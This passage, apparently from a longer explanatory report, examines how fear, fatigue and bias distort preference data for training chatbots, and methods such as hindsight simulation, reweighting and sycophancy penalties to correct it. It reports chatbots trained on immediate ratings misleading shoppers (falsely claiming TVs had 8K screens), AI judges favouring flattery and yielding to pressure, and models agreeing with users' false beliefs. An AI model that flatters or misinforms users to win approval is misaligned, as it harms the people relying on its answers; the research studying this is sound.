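The equivalent for AI answers is to hide which model wrote them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a human check of this kind. The raters saw the question, a reference answer and two responses labelled A and B. They didn't see the models' names or training methods, or which response an automatic scorer had rated higher. They could also call a tie or say that both responses were bad, so they didn't have to choose one.

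Hiding the models' names from raters should reduce the effect of loyalty to a model such as GPT-4o, as long as its style doesn't give it away. Raters can also be influenced by knowing what result the company hopes for, which they learn if staff tell them that they are testing a warmer version of a chatbot. Someone who doesn't know which answers come from the new version could write the instructions and reply to raters' questions, much as an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can run a police line-up.

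In tests of an arthritis drug for dogs, blinding made the comparison with the placebo fairer but didn't stop owners from seeing the improvement they hoped for. Similarly, hiding the names of two models doesn't stop a user's wish for reassurance from affecting his judgment, because he can still see which answer is reassuring.

When a user writes "please tell me this is nothing", the rater can also see which answer the user hopes for. To get a fairer judgement of accuracy, a company could remove that sentence and leave the symptoms. It would have to put the sentence back when asking which answer was kinder, since a kind answer should respond to the plea. Nobody has yet shown that this method would improve preference data.

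Raters could also state their confidence immediately, before explaining their choice or seeing anyone else's. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) reviews research on labelling, some of which found that confidence ratings made combined labels more accurate, although unskilled people tend to overrate themselves. These ratings would help a company give less weight to choices that people barely cared about, but they would not identify frightened people, who may be very sure which answer they prefer.

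### Waiting for the outcome

The man rates the reassuring answer before he knows what is causing the bleeding, so his rating is partly a prediction. If the answer has convinced him that he is fine, he rates it higher. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives a chatbot an incentive to make people too optimistic.

They contrast two ways to value a conversation:

- immediate value = how good the results will be, averaged over what the user *expects* to happen;
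- hindsight value = how good the results will be, averaged over what a *separate model* predicts will happen.

A chatbot can raise the first by changing the user's expectations. If the separate model never sees the chatbot's answer, the chatbot can raise the second only by helping the user act differently. The separate model may still be wrong about the world, but the chatbot can't bias those errors in its own favor.

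The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds simulated results before anyone gives feedback. In the main experiment it worked like this:

1. A simulated shopper who needed a particular feature asked a chatbot about three products. The chatbot could see their prices and features, but the shopper had to ask.
2. The shopper bought one product or none.
3. The simulation revealed whether the purchase had the feature the shopper needed.
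4. An AI acting as the customer compared two such experiences and chose the better one, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these choices.

A purchase that lacked the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when a suitable product cost £400 scored 0.8. As the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while this score fell below zero. In one conversation about three televisions, it said that two had the 8K screen the shopper needed, though neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the shopper that none of the three had one. Its score rose during training.

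Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of the two chatbots. Each person was given a requirement to meet and rated the service twice, once before buyers learned whether their purchase met it and once after.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
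| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a company that relies on thumbs-up ratings, because people were almost as pleased with a chatbot that misled them as with one that didn't. The differences in the other rows are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers the chatbots had written in advance, so the results are better evidence about those conversations than about chatbots in general. Hindsight training also had only a small effect on scores in a separate test of sycophancy, which were 0.667 after hindsight training, 0.700 after ordinary training and 0.685 before either.

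### When hindsight doesn't help

Nobody in the shopping study had a reason to deny the outcome, because the researchers had assigned the requirement and whether a screen had 8K resolution was a matter of fact. A patient can find ways to avoid accepting much worse news, and many people with incurable cancer still expected a cure months into treatment. If the man learns that he has cancer, he may decide that going earlier would have made no difference, and remember the chatbot for keeping him calm.

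He may also never learn the outcome. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. Similarly, if the reassuring answer persuades the man to skip a test and the bleeding stops for a while, he will think the advice was right. Some Claude users expressed regret after acting on a conversation, but a company can't count on regret from people who don't know anything went wrong.

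Simulation could fill this gap by showing what might have happened. But the man could dismiss a simulated diagnosis as scaremongering, so simulation would probably work better with a rater who wasn't afraid of the diagnosis.

Luck is a bigger problem. Suppose the man has a 10% chance of cancer, and a rater sees one simulated future for each pair of answers. In nine futures out of ten, the reassuring answer spares him an unpleasant test that would have found nothing. If the rater always prefers the answer that turned out better, they will choose the reassuring one in 90% of comparisons. That is much worse than the 53% that fear produced in an earlier example, even though this rater is calm and the simulation is accurate.

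Star ratings might not solve this. If a rater gives reassurance five stars when the man is healthy and one when he has cancer, its average rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Advice to have a test might get four stars when the test finds nothing and five when it finds cancer, for an average of 4.1. The scale is too narrow to reflect how much worse a missed cancer is than a wasted morning. It might be better to show raters ten possible futures together and ask which advice they would want if they didn't know which future was theirs.

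Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In experiments Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people thought less of the same medical decision when they heard it had turned out badly. A related error, hindsight bias, makes an event seem more predictable than it was. If the man is diagnosed with cancer, he may blame the chatbot for missing something obvious, though he never told it about his father. Liang and colleagues' shopping task tests neither bias, because whether a product had the required feature didn't depend on luck.

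### Tired raters and happy raters

A company could also decide who works, and when, based on how they are feeling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found signs of fatigue in three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The pattern was clear for two of the three, and agreement between them fell most steeply in the same batches. They may have been clicking without thinking, although similar texts in the later batches could also have lengthened the runs.

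Mortágua designed a system that chooses who labels each item based on people's past accuracy, current mood and fatigue, and tested it on simulated workers. The simulation lowered a worker's accuracy by 6% for each point their mood fell below its usual level on a ten-point scale. It also subtracted 2% or 4% for fatigue once a worker had labelled 50 items, and the same again after every 20 more. The system obtained 37% more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy when the fatigue penalty was 2%, and 42% more when it was 4%. The accuracy of AI models trained on these labels improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%.

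These gains follow largely from the simulation's assumptions. Mortágua gave the system the same rules about mood and fatigue that generated the workers' mistakes, so it was almost certain to benefit from using them. Much of the gain may also have come from sharing out the work. A system that keeps choosing the most accurate person will exhaust them. In the simulation, someone who had labelled 200 items would have lost 16% or 32% of their accuracy. Mortágua didn't test a simple rota, which might have done nearly as well without asking workers how they felt.

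The tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, also had correct answers. It is harder to say what mood a rater should be in to choose between a comforting answer and a frank one. A cheerful rater may underestimate how much a frightened man wants comfort, and a sad rater may overestimate it. If workers lose shifts when they say they are tired, they will soon learn to say they feel fine. Mortágua suggests measuring heart rate or pupil size instead, which would avoid false answers but let an employer monitor its workers' bodies.

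Regular breaks are easier to justify, and so is a rule against giving prompts about grief to people who have just spent hours labelling violent material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that workers may rotate between such tasks for the same contractor, though public records don't show how often. Rules like these could protect raters even if strain turns out not to change their preferences.

### What raters think the AI can do

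A rater's choice may depend on what she expects the AI to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an AI that learns to prefer it and then steers badly will go over the edge.

In one experiment, some people watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips, but in one it drove faster and with less margin for error. People who had seen the crash preferred the more cautious clip more strongly than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability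 that the person who saw the crash gave more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person did.

The group that saw no video didn't differ clearly from either of the others. The analysis also covered only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because many failed attention checks, and it used only answers given with extreme confidence. The experiment shows that a video can change what people choose, but it doesn't show that the new choices would train a better driver.

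Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average of 7.9 points if the simulated rater knew this, and 3.5 if the rater thought it moved at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, it scored −7.4 if the rater knew this, and −8.5 if the rater thought it never did. Accurate beliefs weren't always best, though, because an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time did better when the rater assumed it never did.

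The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the current AI does, including its failures, since a company could use a selective sample to manipulate their choices. Raters judging a medical chatbot may accept "see how it goes" more readily if they imagine a doctor's follow-up call than if they know that the chatbot won't check on the man next week and that this is the only advice he'll get.

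Asking a rater to consider a model's weaknesses seems to conflict with blinding, because she doesn't know which model she is judging. A company could tell her about limitations that both models share and keep their names hidden.

### AI judges

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback from AI or explicit rules, to avoid inheriting raters' biases. An AI judge isn't afraid of having cancer and doesn't need more work, but developers often train AI judges on human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that such judges inevitably inherit the biases in those ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes research in which models trained to predict human preferences sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, as people did.

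Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's and treating agreement as success, which may hide this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that agreement means little if the human answers weren't valid. An AI judge could even make a bias larger. If fear leads 53% of people to choose reassurance, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice will choose reassurance every time.

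AI judges also have biases that are weaker or absent in people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the version with more visual formatting 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists other known biases, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to emotional tone. That sensitivity could matter a good deal when one answer is soothing and the other is alarming.

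Wu adapted the experiment in which people failed to notice that their choices had been swapped, and ran it on 15 AI judges. Each judge chose between two answers, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine judges almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu removed the judges' written reasoning from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

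The judges did worse under open pressure. Wu correctly reminded them which answer they had chosen but pushed them to change it, and the typical judge did so in 91% of trials. Several newer generations of models have since replaced most of these judges. A company can also avoid this weakness by never arguing with a judge, but it can't stop users from arguing with a chatbot in the conversations the judge evaluates.

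An AI judge, like anyone other than the user, may lack information about what the user needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which only the revision based on a user's comment had fixed the problem. Their AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also declare a tie, and the evidence that these revisions had fixed the problem was weak. But it also missed many of the planted errors, preferring the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

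AI judges do better when someone has defined what they should look for. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge based on GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 customer-service cases. Both judged whether a summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the company had promised and accurately reflected the conversation. The AI matched an expert's verdicts better than the annotators did on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

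Clearer instructions can help with matters of opinion too. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 was too generous when it judged suggestions for improving a product's design. One extra sentence telling it to be more conservative raised its agreement with the majority of human judges from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, below the 0.72 between human experts.

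For the man with the bleeding, a doctor could list what a safe answer must contain, such as advice to have a test and a question about his family. An AI judge could then check thousands of answers against that list without his fear affecting the results. The list wouldn't specify how much comfort to give him, and an AI judge that had learned from other frightened people's choices might give comfort too much weight.

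## Detecting and correcting distortion in data already collected

Better questions and better-placed judges only help with feedback a company has yet to collect. The company may already have millions of choices on file, and it can't go back and ask people how they felt when they made them. But it can change how it trains on those choices. It can give suspicious ones less weight, subtract points from answers that agree with a user's mistake, or look for choices that pull the reward model away from a small set of choices the company trusts.

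### Giving suspicious choices less weight

The Bradley–Terry formula can include a rationality parameter, β, which describes how closely a person's choices follow their underlying preferences:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

When β is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, so the choice says nothing about the scores. Developers usually give every choice the same β, but Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each choice its own. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

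β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. β is 0.95 if the judge puts the probability of bias at 0.3, but 0.05 if the judge puts it at 0.5. In the second case, the choice has about a twentieth as much influence on two answers with equal scores.

Suppose three in four people choose the biased answer. If β is 1 for everyone, the biased answer leads by 1.1 points. Any other β shared by everyone changes the size of the lead but not which answer leads. If the biased choices get a β of 0.05 and the rest get 0.95, the unbiased answer leads by about 2.5 points.

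Horter and colleagues tested the rule on multiple-choice questions about well-known reasoning errors. One dataset has 205 questions on eight errors, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The other has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 kinds of error, of which the researchers used 29. They trained models on preference records they created themselves, without human raters. For each question, three records marked the biased answer as preferred and one marked the correct answer as preferred.

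| Model | Correct, smaller dataset | Correct, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 42% |
| Trained with the same β for every choice | about 10% | about 2% |
| Trained with β set by the judge | 49% | 68% |

The improvement over ordinary training is very large, but the smaller dataset had only 21 test questions, so the rise from 41% to 49% could be due to chance.

Success depended on how reliably the judge detected each kind of error. On the larger dataset, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds it detected over 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find those on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts on them.

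These are textbook errors with known answers, and most of them probably appear many times in an AI judge's training data. Nobody has tested the rule on fear or attachment, and a judge might share the bias it is supposed to detect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made answers to 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy, more flattering. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. The three judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. A judge that favors flattery this often may not flag a person's choice of a flattering answer as distorted.

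Even a perfect judge could correct too much. In the worked example, 80 of every 100 choices come from calm people, who split 40 to 40. The other 20 come from frightened people, 13 of whom choose reassurance and 7 the test. If the judge identifies all 13 and their weight falls to zero, 40 choices of reassurance and 47 of the test remain. Reassurance drops from 53% to 46%, below the 50% found among calm people, because ten of the 13 would have chosen it even if calm. With λ at 0.1, the trained model would reassure 17% of the time, instead of 77% without the correction.

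Ignoring all 20 frightened people would give the right answer here. Yet when Horter and colleagues based β only on the situation and not on the answer chosen, the model did no better than after ordinary training. Every question in their data was a trap, so distrusting the situation meant distrusting good and bad choices equally. In the patient example, only some people are frightened, and they are hard to identify. If a calm man and a frightened man type the same words and pick the same answer, their stored rows are identical and the judge cannot tell them apart.

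### Subtracting points for agreement

Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems explain when training increases sycophancy, correct the score and leave the stored choices unchanged. They look for a correction that stops training from making a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start, while keeping the new policy as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce.

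With the weights of e^(score/λ) used earlier, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by the average weight of the agreeing answers divided by the average weight of the correcting ones. To cancel an increase, we have to divide the weight of every agreeing answer by that same ratio, which we can do by subtracting a fixed number of points from each of their scores:

agreement penalty = λ × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

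The penalty takes the same number of points from every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change the odds of one agreeing answer relative to another, or of one correction relative to another. If the ratio is 1 or less, training wouldn't increase agreement, so the penalty is zero.

For the frightened patient, with λ at 0.1, the two weights are 3.3 and 1. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(3.3), or 0.12. This equals the gap in scores that fear created, so the model goes back to reassuring the patient half the time.

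The penalty needed can differ from the average gap in scores. In the earlier example where one correction in ten was unusually kind and clear, agreement scored 0.7 higher than correction on average. A penalty of 0.40 is enough when λ is 2. No penalty is needed when λ is 0.5, because the harder training already favours the kind corrections.

The method prevents agreement from increasing but doesn't reduce the agreement already in the starting model. If that model reassured people too often, the corrected one will too. And if 60% of calm people preferred reassurance because it was kinder, the penalty would remove the effect of their preference along with the effect of fear.

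Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe a single penalty for all prompts that convey a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Suppose a detector misses one reassuring answer in five, perhaps because the answer is worded as a cautious maybe. With λ at 0.1 and a penalty of 0.12, the model would still reassure 59% of the time, and training would increase the share of its answers that are reassuring but undetected from 10% to 27%.

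The detector also has to identify when agreement is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an AI grader that distinguishes claims the evidence refutes from claims that merely lack support, and from personal experiences that nobody else can check. On 299 answers, it agreed 92% of the time with the majority of three of the researchers, who had discussed their disagreements before settling on labels. The man's claim that he is sure it's only piles would be a hard case for any such system. If he has a 10% chance of cancer, he is probably right about the piles but wrong to be sure, and a penalty that applied only to false beliefs might miss that mistake.

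Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training, but they point to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). In that paper, Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier on about 400 examples to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the classifier's score from the reward. They then had a language model comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the ordinary reward, but less closely when the penalty was applied.

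This is encouraging, but the language model never trained against the classifier, so it could not have learned to evade it. The result also varied between reward models. With a second one, choosing from more comments reduced sycophancy even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models with an agreement penalty in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. Their prompts gave evidence on a question and included someone who claimed authority and pushed an opinion. The reward had up to five parts, one of which penalised hedging and agreement with the pushed opinion. Sycophancy fell in all five models, and by up to 17 points on a separate test with other kinds of pressure. Without safeguards, though, training had produced short, noncommittal answers. None of the five parts of the reward came from human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether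 a penalty can cancel a bias in those preferences.

A penalty can also target the wrong thing. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting points when an answer's emotional tone is too similar to the user's, with settings it describes as theoretical. If the man writes in a panic, "you're fine, don't worry" might avoid the penalty because it sounds calm, while an answer that acknowledged his fear and told him to book a test could lose points.

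### Tracing harm to particular choices

A developer who has a small set of trusted choices can ask which of the others make the reward model worse at predicting them. Retraining the model without each choice in turn would take far too long. An influence function estimates the effect of giving one choice slightly more weight:

influence of a choice = −(gradient for the trusted set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient for the choice)

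A gradient is the direction in which changing the reward model's parameters would increase its error fastest. H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the error on all the training data, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits a change in the parameters. A positive result means that the choice increases the error on the trusted set. If doctors' trusted choices favour the answer that urges a test, choosing reassurance in a similar case will probably give a positive result.

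Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using 15,000 choices from the HH-RLHF data. In one experiment, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers and used a trusted set of 2,629 choices of a shorter answer. In another, they reversed 4.2% to favour answers that two AI models had rated as more sycophantic and used a trusted set of 171 choices of a less sycophantic answer.

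Given a random pair of one reversed and one unreversed label, the method ranks the reversed one as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other ranking methods tested reached about 60% at best. But reversed labels were rare, so catching 80% of those reversed towards sycophancy would mean flagging about 7,800 choices, of which only 500 would be reversed. Some of the others may have been sycophantic choices by the original raters. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which labels people should check than which to delete.

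Min and colleagues also looked for bias in the original labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, compared the answers again without knowing which one the first rater had chosen. They disagreed with 55 of the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful for sycophancy, and with 33 of 100 chosen at random. For length, the figures were 47 and 13. The method finds labels that other people dispute, although the high rate of disagreement in the random samples suggests that many of these choices were close.

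The trusted set can be small, since performance stopped improving at about 50 choices for length and 100 for sycophancy. Its contents matter much more. When Min and colleagues used choices of longer answers as the trusted set, the method ranked labels that had been reversed to favour length as less harmful than the others about 80% of the time. Using a trusted set from a different collection of conversations reduced the method's success on length from 80% to 62%.

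Correcting the labels can also go too far. After the researchers reversed the 6.3% of labels ranked most harmful for sycophancy, the reward model's accuracy on the trusted set rose from 56% to 72%, above the 63% it reached with the untampered labels. This gain is partly circular, because the researchers had used the trusted set to decide which labels to reverse. The model's accuracy on choices where people had preferred the more sycophantic answer fell from 74% to 68%, and some of those choices may have been sensible.

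For the man with the bleeding, a trusted set from doctors could help a reward model learn that three weeks of bleeding calls for a test. But the set wouldn't show which choices came from fear, because all 53 choices of reassurance have the same influence if they involve the same prompt and answers. Fear changed only three of them. A developer who reversed all 53 would replace patients' preferences with doctors' judgement. That is reasonable if the reward model is meant to score medical accuracy, but not if it is meant to predict what patients like.

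### Why an outside standard is necessary

None of these corrections can recover a fact that nobody reported. If the man leaves out his father's cancer and how long he has been bleeding, a judge would have no reason to give his choice less weight, an agreement detector would find no false belief, and a doctor's trusted choice might match his. The company would have to get the missing facts from him or from his medical records.

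Even when the prompt is complete, no one can tell from the choices alone which are distorted, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general terms. Someone has to supply an outside standard. Horter and colleagues had the correct answers to their questions and used some of them to set θ and k and to adjust the judge. Shapira and colleagues assume that the developer knows which beliefs are false.

Checking a model against itself can reduce sycophancy without correcting the model's mistaken beliefs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a "truth serum", a scoring rule that rewards honest answers by comparing them with other answers instead of with the truth. On one dataset, it reduced sycophancy from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. But the paper acknowledges that if the model's beliefs were already wrong, the same reward would preserve the error. For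 example, a model that believed the risk of bleeding was lower than it is would keep underestimating it, and what the user said would influence its answers less.

The standard can come from a later outcome, such as a test result, or from an expert's judgement. A trusted sample can combine the two by having doctors judge cases whose final diagnosis is known, as long as those cases resemble the ones in the stored data.

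AI judges are cheaper, but their instructions can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges reward a small model for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. They chose these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Instructions that emphasised these qualities produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down.

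The size of the sample depends on its purpose. Fifty trusted choices may be enough to find which kind of choice causes problems, but not to measure a small bias. Suppose a company asks 400 calm people to choose between the two answers to see whether the 53% in its data is too high. Chance would typically move their result by 2.5 points, almost as much as the three-point effect of fear. With 2,500 people, chance would typically move it by one point.

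Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately by type of claim and type of user, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where people need correction. They found a stronger preference for answers that validated the user when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A company could start by collecting trusted judgements of conversations with such users and of medical conversations.

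Measuring a bias before correcting it also guards against correcting one that isn't there. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to prefer good answers to artificially flattering ones. Before this training, the models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Afterwards, they disagreed with people's choices about flattery 44.4% of the time, up from 40.6%.

### Overriding what people said

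People may object if a company gives their stated preference a twentieth of its normal weight because software classified them as frightened. Horter and colleagues accept that letting an AI overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

That is a good defence for the gambler's fallacy, where the person has made a mistake about probability and would probably want it corrected. It is weaker for fear, because wanting comfort on a bad night isn't a mistake in reasoning, and no experiment can show that the man should have wanted something else. Discounting fear is also unfair, because the chatbot would learn how to talk to frightened people mainly from calm ones. If β is 0.05 for frightened people and 0.95 for calm ones, it takes about 20 frightened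 patients to match the influence of one calm person.

Uncorrected ratings also reflect the company's choices. It decides which question to ask, whose answers to store and how heavily to train on them, and heavy training can turn a small bias into a large one. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had been collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for some time, seemed not to have used them as a training reward before its April 2025 update. The users who gave those ratings had not been deciding whether the model should become more flattering.

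The case for overriding a rating is strongest when the rater makes a claim that someone can check. A doctor can disagree with the man about which answer is more accurate without telling him what to value. If he says only that he prefers the reassuring answer, the company could ask him, once he knows his test result, how much that comfort should count. If he says that the answer let him sleep and that he booked the test the next morning, the company would have little reason to discount his choice.
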